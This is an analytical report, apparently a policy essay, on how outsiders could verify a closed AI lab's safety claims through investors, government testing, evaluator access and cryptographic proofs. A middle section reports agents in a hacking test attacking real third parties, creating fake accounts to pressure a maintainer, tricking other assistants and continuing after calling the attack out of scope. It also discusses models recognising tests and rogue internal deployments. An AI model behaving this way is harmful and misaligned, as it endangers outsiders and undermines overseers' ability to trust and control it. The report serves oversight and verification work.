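Competition to invest makes investors less willing to ask hard questions, as Peterson's testimony showed. When SSI was founded, Daniel Gross told Bloomberg that raising capital would not be one of its problems, and he was right. The Information, which quoted him, had little concern about rich people risking their own wealth on SSI but worried that venture firms would bet the money of their limited partners, the pension funds, universities and others whose capital they manage. Limited partners are even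 further from the research than the firms are.

Confidentiality terms may keep the public from learning about a problem that an investor finds. An SEC rule bars companies from using such terms to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. But the rule does not protect an investor who tells a newspaper that the lab's security is weak, and doing so would also lower the value of the investor's own shares.

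### The case for trusting investors

A lab's founders can still be prosecuted for making false statements to investors. Federal securities law applies to private share sales as well as public ones, and Holmes went to prison for what she told private investors. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that he had claimed AI was making purchases that workers in the Philippines were completing by hand. A founder who told Nvidia that a model had passed a safety test it had failed would risk similar charges.

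This protection depends on the founder saying something specific. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, covers false statements and half-truths about facts that matter to investors, but the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that it does not cover pure silence. An investor who wants this protection therefore has to ask a precise question and get the answer in writing. People who never bought shares cannot sue under the rule, even if the lab's model harmed them.

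Large investors can also insist on an outside review. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues proposed would cost about a tenth of one percent of what Greenoaks invested. A firm investing that much could make part of the payment conditional on an audit and ask SSI to publish the auditor's conclusion. The audit would help investors who lack the expertise to judge the research themselves, and publishing the conclusion would help outsiders. No SSI investor has announced such a condition. Investors may have imposed one privately, but the public could not rely on it.

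### What a public offering adds

An American company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the SEC. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, but the public couldn't read the filing until October 26. Mowshowitz wrote in his November 19 newsletter that the share sale was due that day.

A company must describe the main risks of buying its shares, and Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its risk section has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600 (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026).

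Companies list every danger they can think of because an investor who was warned has a weaker case in court, so the length of the risk section is not a good measure of candour. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objected that the filing has little about risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

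The filing is more useful on control and commercial pressure. According to Mowshowitz, it shows that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern the company. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing. It also tells investors that it plans to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A similar admission by SSI would help outsiders a great deal in assessing the insulation claim, but a private company does not have to make one in public.

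The legal standard is tougher as well. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a seriously misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to check. After listing, the company has to publish audited accounts every year. SEC rules adopted in 2023 also require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A theft of model weights could easily qualify, whereas California's SB 53 requires a lab to report such a theft only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

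Even so, a listed lab need not publish its safety tests unless investors would consider them important. SSI is under no pressure to list. Federal law generally requires a company to start public reporting once 2,000 people hold its shares, not counting staff who received them as pay, and a lab can raise billions from far fewer investors.

### What the investment implies about SSI

Nvidia's investment is some evidence that SSI's research is promising, but how much depends on Nvidia's motives. Suppose an outsider thinks SSI's research is equally likely to be strong or weak. An investor interested only in the research might back 80% of strong labs and 20% of weak ones, so its investment would raise the chance that SSI's research is strong from 50% to 80%. A chipmaker that also wants a customer might back 80% of strong labs and 50% of weak ones, so its investment would raise the chance only to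 about 62%. These investment rates are guesses.

The earlier investors reportedly had limited insight, so they add little to this. Some may have followed others into the round, so ten names on the list may not represent ten separate judgements. Strong research also supports only part of the capability claim. A model may impress investors because it can do something dangerous.

Investment in SSI barely supports its behaviour, security and process claims, because nobody has reported that an investor examined them. If investors would have backed SSI whether or not its weights were well guarded, their decision is not evidence about its security. An outsider could learn more by asking Nvidia whether its "rare access" included any safety test results. Nvidia could answer yes or no without revealing SSI's methods.

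In 2024 Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would be "fully insulated" from the pressures of handling a complicated product and competing in a rat race, GZERO Media reported. With $8 billion and about 50 staff, SSI can go without revenue for longer than most labs, although a tenfold increase in computing will use up the money faster. But the investors who supplied that money will eventually want a return, a pressure Sutskever did not mention. SSI's launch statement describes them as aligned with its goal, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the contracts.

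## Testing by government institutes when there is no release date

Most investors could not test an SSI model thoroughly even if the company let them, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could. These government institutes examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, with the developers' consent. Usually, a company gives them access to a nearly finished model, they report what they find, and the company then releases it. SSI plans no release until it has built superintelligence, so tests of its models would have to be scheduled around something else.

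### How the institutes get models

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to look for national security risks before release, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

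Five companies are known to have such agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta and SSI are not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab now takes part.

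By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified environments. CAISI could therefore test the models of a lab that never releases anything, if the lab agreed. SSI could give CAISI access for testing without this counting as deployment under California's SB 53, which excludes access given mainly to evaluate a model.

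AISI's main published results from late 2026 are about models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither AISI nor CAISI has announced an agreement with SSI, and SSI's few public posts do not mention one. A confidential agreement is possible, since NIST does not say whose unreleased models CAISI has examined.

### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Developers may submit certain advanced models to a group of federal agencies for review 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials had earlier considered a 90-day period. According to Mondaq, the order says it cannot be used to create compulsory licensing or pre-clearance.

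The agencies had 60 days to design the details (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). The White House met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still not public on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

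Some details came out through the companies. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that officials showed the framework to more than ten companies on August 4. Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models the framework covers, and the threshold is secret. The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. SSI's models are closed, and one of them might be good enough at hacking to qualify. But the government's 30-day review period is counted back from the release date, so a lab with no release date has no review period.

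The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on other companies. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. In mid-June the Commerce Department had used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. SSI has no customers, so such a threat matters less to it. However, an order restricting foreign access to its models could disrupt its work because it has an office in Tel Aviv.

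In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Neither requires releasing a model, so SSI could have signed, as its investor Nvidia did.

### What AISI's network test shows about capability

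In December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into an earlier network, The Last Ones, which a model first completed in April. AISI left no such route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own way in.

| Model | Result | Median cost per success |
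|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 |

These figures come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results do not reflect the models' performance with safeguards on, as they are for the public. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI intended. No security staff were defending the network, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model could avoid detection in a real company.

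Even so, the result is strong evidence of what these two models can do, and a tester could get the same kind of evidence from SSI without seeing its code. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts, its true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. AISI's results also supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

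A failure is much weaker evidence. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more compute or different prompts. If SSI's model failed all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have over a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Those 20 runs would cost about $3,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

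### What the July attack shows about behaviour

AISI learned by accident that AI agents in a hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*.

AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions (Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. That is about 21%, compared with about 1% for the other models together. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned some safety filters off.

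In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed.

To find out why the model had done this, AISI then replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

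An outsider who had only asked Mythos 5 about its intentions would have been reassured. SSI could show an investor a model that answers safety questions very well, but the investor would not learn from those answers how the model behaves several hours into a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models did the same thing. In these scenarios, the models had to solve a hacking exercise and could attack an unrelated third party to get further.

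| Developer | Model | Share of samples in which it tried to deliver malicious code to a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures are harder to interpret than the high ones. Anthropic's newer models attacked less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. It said in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently when it believed that its targets were real.

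### How much access a tester needs

AISI's investigators could read the models' full written reasoning, which most outsiders never see, but they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. They suspected that training had rewarded task completion too strongly, though their evidence was indirect.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets testers send a model inputs and study its outputs. It points out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss rare failures and deliberately hidden triggers. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

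The researchers recommended two further kinds of access. White-box access lets a tester study the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it (train it a little further), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the code and the lab's own test results. Some of the researchers worked for Apollo Research, which sells such tests, but their argument has held up well. AISI could tell what Mythos 5 did from its outputs and reasoning, but could not establish why without the training records.

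*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes simple prompting as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence about the actual system, and adds that it works regardless of the system's internals. That would be useful at SSI, whose new research direction may have produced models that existing interpretability tools do not fit.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses these distinctions to define three levels of evaluator access. These levels grade a tester's access to a particular model, while Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels grade an audit of a whole company. The conclusions in the last column are examples.

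| Level | What the tester gets | What this allows | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning; minimal information | Running set tasks and trying to provoke bad behaviour | "The model broke into our test network" |
| AL2 | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word; substantial information | More precise measurement, and tests aimed at gaps in the lab's own | "We looked where the lab's tests were weakest and found no such ability" |
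| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning; comprehensive information | Training the model for the dangerous task, and studying its internal calculations | "Even after we trained it for this task, the model failed" |

AL1 can be enough to prove that a model is dangerous, but a lab needs AL3, or something close to it, to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability. AL3 could also help with models that detect tests, because a tester could look inside the model for signs of suspicion that do not appear in its output. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when it suppressed such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests.

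Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations take more than 20 working days. SSI has no launch date to meet, so it would have less reason than Anthropic to hurry its testers.

### Reviews of models in internal use

Between February and March 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, ran a pilot examining models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge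 (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

The arrangement was voluntary, and the companies approved what METR published about them. According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. If so, METR may have asked more companies than the four it named. METR also relied on each company's word that the models it shared were its best.

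METR has also checked a lab's written argument. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that it could review the part of a February 2026 risk report about AI automating research (METR, 2026). SSI would have to write its own report before it could ask for a similar review, but it would not have to publish the report.

Outside reviews can help uncover problems that a lab has missed despite having full access to its own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. It found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer reading (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).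 The wider search found no other case as serious. SSI has published no sign that it has done such a search.

### Triggers that could replace a release

METR's pilot covered a fixed period, regardless of what the companies were about to launch. Using a fixed period is one of several ways to schedule tests of a lab like SSI.

| Trigger | Advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Gives the earliest warning, so testers can examine the plan and the previous model | The new model does not exist yet |
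| Compute milestone | Chip suppliers can confirm it | Misses improvements that need little computing |
| Capability threshold | Aims directly at the danger | The lab has to test itself honestly and report the result |
| Internal use | Comes when the model can start to do harm inside the lab | The lab decides when testing turns into use |
| Fixed calendar | Does not depend on the lab reporting anything | A new model may appear the day after a visit |

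A compute milestone should be set relative to the last model tested, because any fixed number will go out of date. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which also counts better methods) or six months of further improvements to a model. If SSI's chip supply and largest training run both grew tenfold in a year, a fourfold rule would trigger one or two tests that year. But SSI could make a breakthrough in its methods between milestones.

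OpenAI has applied a capability threshold before a release, announcing that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for an upcoming model (OpenAI). But a lab can avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold by not testing for the capability, and SSI has not said that it runs such tests.

The start of internal use is the trigger for testing that best fits the risks of an unreleased model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI now runs an alignment test that can block a model before staff use it (OpenAI), so a lab can identify when internal use begins. An outside rule could define that start as the first day on which anyone outside the model's test team uses the model, or on which the model can change the lab's code.

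Testing on a fixed schedule is the best safeguard against a lab that reports nothing, but the tests have to be frequent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every Zero Energy run. By December, two later OpenAI models had solved it in every run they finished. An institute that tested once a year could miss that whole change.

A sensible rule for SSI would require a full test before each new model enters general internal use, and a short visit every three months to check that the company has reported every such model.

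### A sample visit to a closed lab

The following plan assumes that SSI has agreed to a full test by five people over 20 working days. No institute has published such a plan for SSI.

1. **Before the visit.** The lab and the institute agree in writing on access, secrecy and what the institute may publish. Google and Nvidia send the institute the total chip-hours they have supplied.
2. **Days 1 and 2.** The lab lists every large model it has trained and who uses each one. The testers compare the list with the chip-hours and ask about any large gap.
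3. **Day 3.** The testers, not the lab, choose two models: the most capable one and the one that staff use most. They record a digital fingerprint of each set of weights, so that a later visit can establish whether the model has changed.
4. **Days 4 to 10.** They run hacking and other dangerous-capability tests on the lab's own machines, with safeguards off and no internet connection. Lab staff fine-tune one copy for the hardest task while the testers watch.
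5. **Days 8 to 14.** They put the models through long tasks in which breaking a rule would help, and read the reasoning. Some of the tasks are copies of real work from the lab, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test.
6. **Days 11 to 16.** They read a random sample of the past 90 days' internal logs, after secretly planting some examples of bad behaviour for the lab's monitoring to find.
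7. **Days 15 to 17.** They interview staff one at a time, without managers, about delayed runs and ignored warnings.
8. **Days 18 to 20.** They write a full report for the lab's board and a one-page public statement. The lab may remove secrets but may not change the conclusions.

The public statement could read: "We tested two of the four models on the lab's list. Neither broke out of our test environment in 24 attempts. The list was consistent with the records of the lab's suppliers, but we cannot rule out that it omits a smaller model."

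This visit would test the capability and behaviour claims directly and give some evidence on process. It would barely test the security claim, which needs a separate team of attackers, and could not test insulation.

### Objections

The institutes have no legal power to make SSI accept testing, and the June order rules out using it to create a compulsory scheme. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but only from a company that the AI Act covers. Bills now before Congress might change the American position. For now, testing depends on SSI's consent. SSI has one good reason to agree, which is that a public statement from AISI or CAISI would support its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities and would not reveal its research.

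Limited capacity is a bigger problem for the institutes than for SSI. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Tests quickly stop being useful, so an institute that added regular visits to closed labs would have less time to build new ones. But the work of building a test does not grow with the number of labs, and AISI already plans to run Zero Energy on models from other companies. If the visit took 60 working days of SSI staff time, that would be about half of one percent of the roughly 11,000 days a company of 50 people works in a year.

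SSI would probably object most strongly to the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester with access to a model's internal probabilities could work out details of its design, and that evaluators who visit several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them. They think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably handle this, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester opens, and on-site document rooms. Running the tests on SSI's machines would keep the weights in the building, but it would also let SSI see the tests, so the institute would need to hold some back for the next visit.

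Testing can itself cause harm. AISI's July incident, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during hacking tests with safeguards removed, so more tests would give models more chances to escape. AISI kept internet access off throughout Zero Energy, which removes the most obvious escape route. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend having AI systems monitor the tests. However, they warn that a model like Mythos 5 may convince itself that an attack is allowed, and a monitor that reads its reasoning may then accept that justification.

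A passed test could also give false reassurance, because SSI could quote the result for years, even after retraining the model, and most readers would not ask which version the institute had tested or with what access. The institute can limit this by having its public statement expire, for example after three months or at the next major training run, whichever comes first. The institute should also publish the full statement on its own site, so that SSI cannot release only the reassuring half.

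## Proving facts about a model without revealing the model

A tester who spends 20 days inside a closed lab learns many of its secrets, and everyone else has to trust the tester's account. With cryptography and special chips, the lab can instead convince an outsider of one stated fact, such as a test score, while keeping its weights, data and methods secret.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), written before most of today's tools existed, examined how far AI developers could make "verifiable claims" about their systems and how other people could assess them. Its suggestions ranged from outside audits to better security features on AI chips. It also warned that such claims are only part of trustworthy development, since a lab could prove many small facts and still be reckless.

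### Commitments

The simplest of these tools is a commitment. The lab runs a document through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common hash function), and publishes the string. Changing one comma in the document gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same string. The lab can keep the document secret for years, and when it hands the document over, anyone can hash it again and confirm that it is the same one.

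Suppose SSI's board approved a training run on March 1 and SSI published a hash of the approval memo that day. An auditor who read the memo in 2029 could check it against the hash and know that it was written no later than March 1. SSI would need to add a long random string to the memo before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could hash likely wordings, such as "approved" and "not approved", until one matched.

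Computing a hash takes almost no effort, and an outsider has to trust only the hash function and the date of publication. But a lab can hash a false memo as easily as a true one. It could also hash one memo that approves a run and another that delays it, then reveal whichever looks better later. To prevent this, the lab could number its hashes publicly and agree to show an auditor every document behind them.

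A lab can hash a model's weights in the same way. The result identifies the model exactly, because altering a single weight changes it.

### The warhead protocol

With a commitment, the outsider sees either nothing or the whole document. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea cryptographers introduced in the 1980s, shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. One of the easiest versions to picture involves nuclear warheads.

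Arms inspectors may want to confirm that an object a country plans to dismantle is a real warhead, but the country will not let them learn its design. Earlier proposals put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector, which hides the measurements and gives only a verdict. According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, such barriers make inspection systems more complicated and harder to certify. Their protocol largely avoids them:

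1. The host country provides the test item and a reference item, which both sides accept as a real warhead.
2. The plan is to fire neutrons through each item onto an array of detectors, which would normally record a secret image. So the host first loads two arrays with the negative of the reference item's image. Detectors that will receive many neutrons start with a low count, and those that will receive few start with a high one.
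3. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which item.
4. The neutrons add to the counts already there. If an item matches the reference, every detector ends near the same total, and the inspector sees a blank picture.

A host with a fake warhead could load one array with the fake's own negative, but would have to guess where the inspector would put that array. A wrong guess spoils the picture. The inspector therefore has a 1/2 chance of catching a fake in one round and a 1 − (1/2)^*n* chance in *n* rounds, or about 97% for five. Glaser and Goldston (2015) rounded the five-round figure down to 95%.

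*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) presented simulations in which the method detected the removal of material from a test object while revealing nothing about a genuine one. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the method with real neutron detectors. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a rival technique that hides the warhead's design with a physical version of a hash. Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the original protocol in September 2014, but no arms treaty is known to use it.

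An AI auditor can copy the protocol's order of moves. The host has to finish its preparations before the inspector makes a random choice, so it can't prepare for that choice. Otherwise the analogy with a model is weak. The protocol shows that two objects match, which is useful because one of them is a reference item that both sides already accept as genuine. Nobody has a reference model that everyone accepts as safe, and showing that two models match only requires comparing two hashes.

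A warhead is also a single object that a country can take apart in front of inspectors, whereas a lab can copy its weights, and a proof about one copy does not show what the lab does with the others. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, while neutrons pass through a warhead in the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

### Proving a test result

For a model, the statement might be that the model with this hash scored 92% on these questions. A lab could prove it by giving the auditor the weights to run. A zero-knowledge proof has to convince the auditor without revealing the weights, and checking it should take far less work than running the model.

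*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that such proofs combine commitments with two other techniques. One of them, sumcheck, checks the huge sums that make up most of a neural network's computation. As a small example, suppose a lab claims that *f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + *b* + 3*ab*, added up over the four combinations in which *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, comes to 9.

1. The lab adds up over *b* only and sends the auditor what remains, 7*a* + 1. The auditor tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
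2. The auditor picks a random value for *a*, say 5, for which 7*a* + 1 is 36. The lab now has to show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 36.
3. The lab sends *f*(5, *b*) = 16*b* + 10. The auditor tries 0 and 1 again and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The auditor picks a random value for *b*, say 4, and works out *f*(5, 4) directly. It is 74, and so is 16 × 4 + 10.

A lab that falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. The right and wrong formulas are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so a random choice among billions of numbers would almost certainly expose the lie later. Every round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In a real proof, *f* depends on the weights. The auditor checks the last value against the lab's commitment, and random masking keeps the exchange from leaking the weights.

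The other technique, a lookup, covers the steps that are not simple sums. The lab proves that each pair of input and output it used appears in a public table.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. According to Xia and colleagues, a system called zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a full run of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) on a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 1,000 such runs would cost about $64 and take one chip about 26 hours.

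Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve system hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token of the model's output.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) was designed for audits, and its steps follow an order similar to the warhead inspectors'. The auditor first chooses what to measure and what counts as a pass. The measure could be how strongly the model favours refusing a set of dangerous requests. The lab then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test questions only after that, so the lab can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the lab runs the model and proves the score.

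| System | What the lab proves | Size of model | Reported cost | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Just under 15 minutes on one chip | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens that the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations, not the whole proof | Liang and colleagues |
| Sable | A complete answer, without hiding the weights | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
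| FlashProve | By default, one token of the output | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | Solberg |

These figures come from different chips and settings, so they give only a rough comparison. The proofs also cover only a converted version of the model. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds slightly differently from one run to the next, so developers of these proof systems first convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. If a lab proved a safety score for the converted model while its staff used the original, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one in use.

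Some checks are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the lab commits to the model's internal values and then reveals a few of them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. But the lab has to reveal those values, and in one version some weights, so the method is a poor fit for a company like SSI.

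### Proofs about training, data and compute

A test result describes the finished model. Some claims are about how the lab made it, for example that a list of papers on dangerous viruses was not in the training data. A hash of a clean dataset would not be enough, because the lab could have trained on a different one. ZkAudit, from Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, closes that gap in four steps:

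1. The lab publishes a hash of every training example and takes the order of training from a public source of random numbers.
2. It trains the model and produces proofs that it updated the weights correctly.
3. It publishes the proofs with a hash of the final weights.
4. An outsider sends a question in the form of a program. The lab runs it on the hidden data or weights and returns the answer with another proof.

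The researchers tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking 1,020 flower photographs against a copyright holder's image cost $108. The cheapest audit, a rough check on whether the recommender had pushed an item down its rankings, cost $0.42. The most expensive needed two training runs and cost $8,456.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, or overall design. This may be what SSI most wants to hide, since its "new research direction" could well be a new architecture. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against poisoned data. If someone had slipped examples into the dataset to give the model a hidden flaw, the proof would still confirm that the lab had trained on them correctly.

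Scale is the larger obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving a model's training as much harder than proving its use, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a $111 million frontier run would cost about $111 billion, roughly 14 times what SSI has raised.

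An auditor could avoid most of that by checking a sample of steps. Suppose a run has a million steps, the lab commits to the weights after each one, and the auditor then picks which steps the lab must prove. To have a 90% chance of catching a lab that cheated on 1% of the steps, the auditor needs ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 230 steps. Proving those would add roughly 23% to the run's compute. But a lab that cheated on a single step would almost always go undetected, and one step might be enough to insert a flaw.

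A proof of training can also support a claim about how much compute a run used, because the model's size, the number of steps and the amount of data per step determine how many operations the run took. It can't show that the lab did no other training runs. For that, an outsider would need suppliers' records or logging built into the chips.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation in isolation and can attest to outsiders which code it ran. The 2020 report called on chip designers to add such features to AI chips. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to have them.

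*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a secure enclave works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, it encrypts everything in its memory so the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result. An outsider compares this hash with the hash of a program that people have inspected. If they match, the outsider knows what the enclave will do with any secrets it receives.

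The lab may also want to hide parts of its own code. The method that Trask and colleagues describe lets the lab black out those parts, but the hidden code can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

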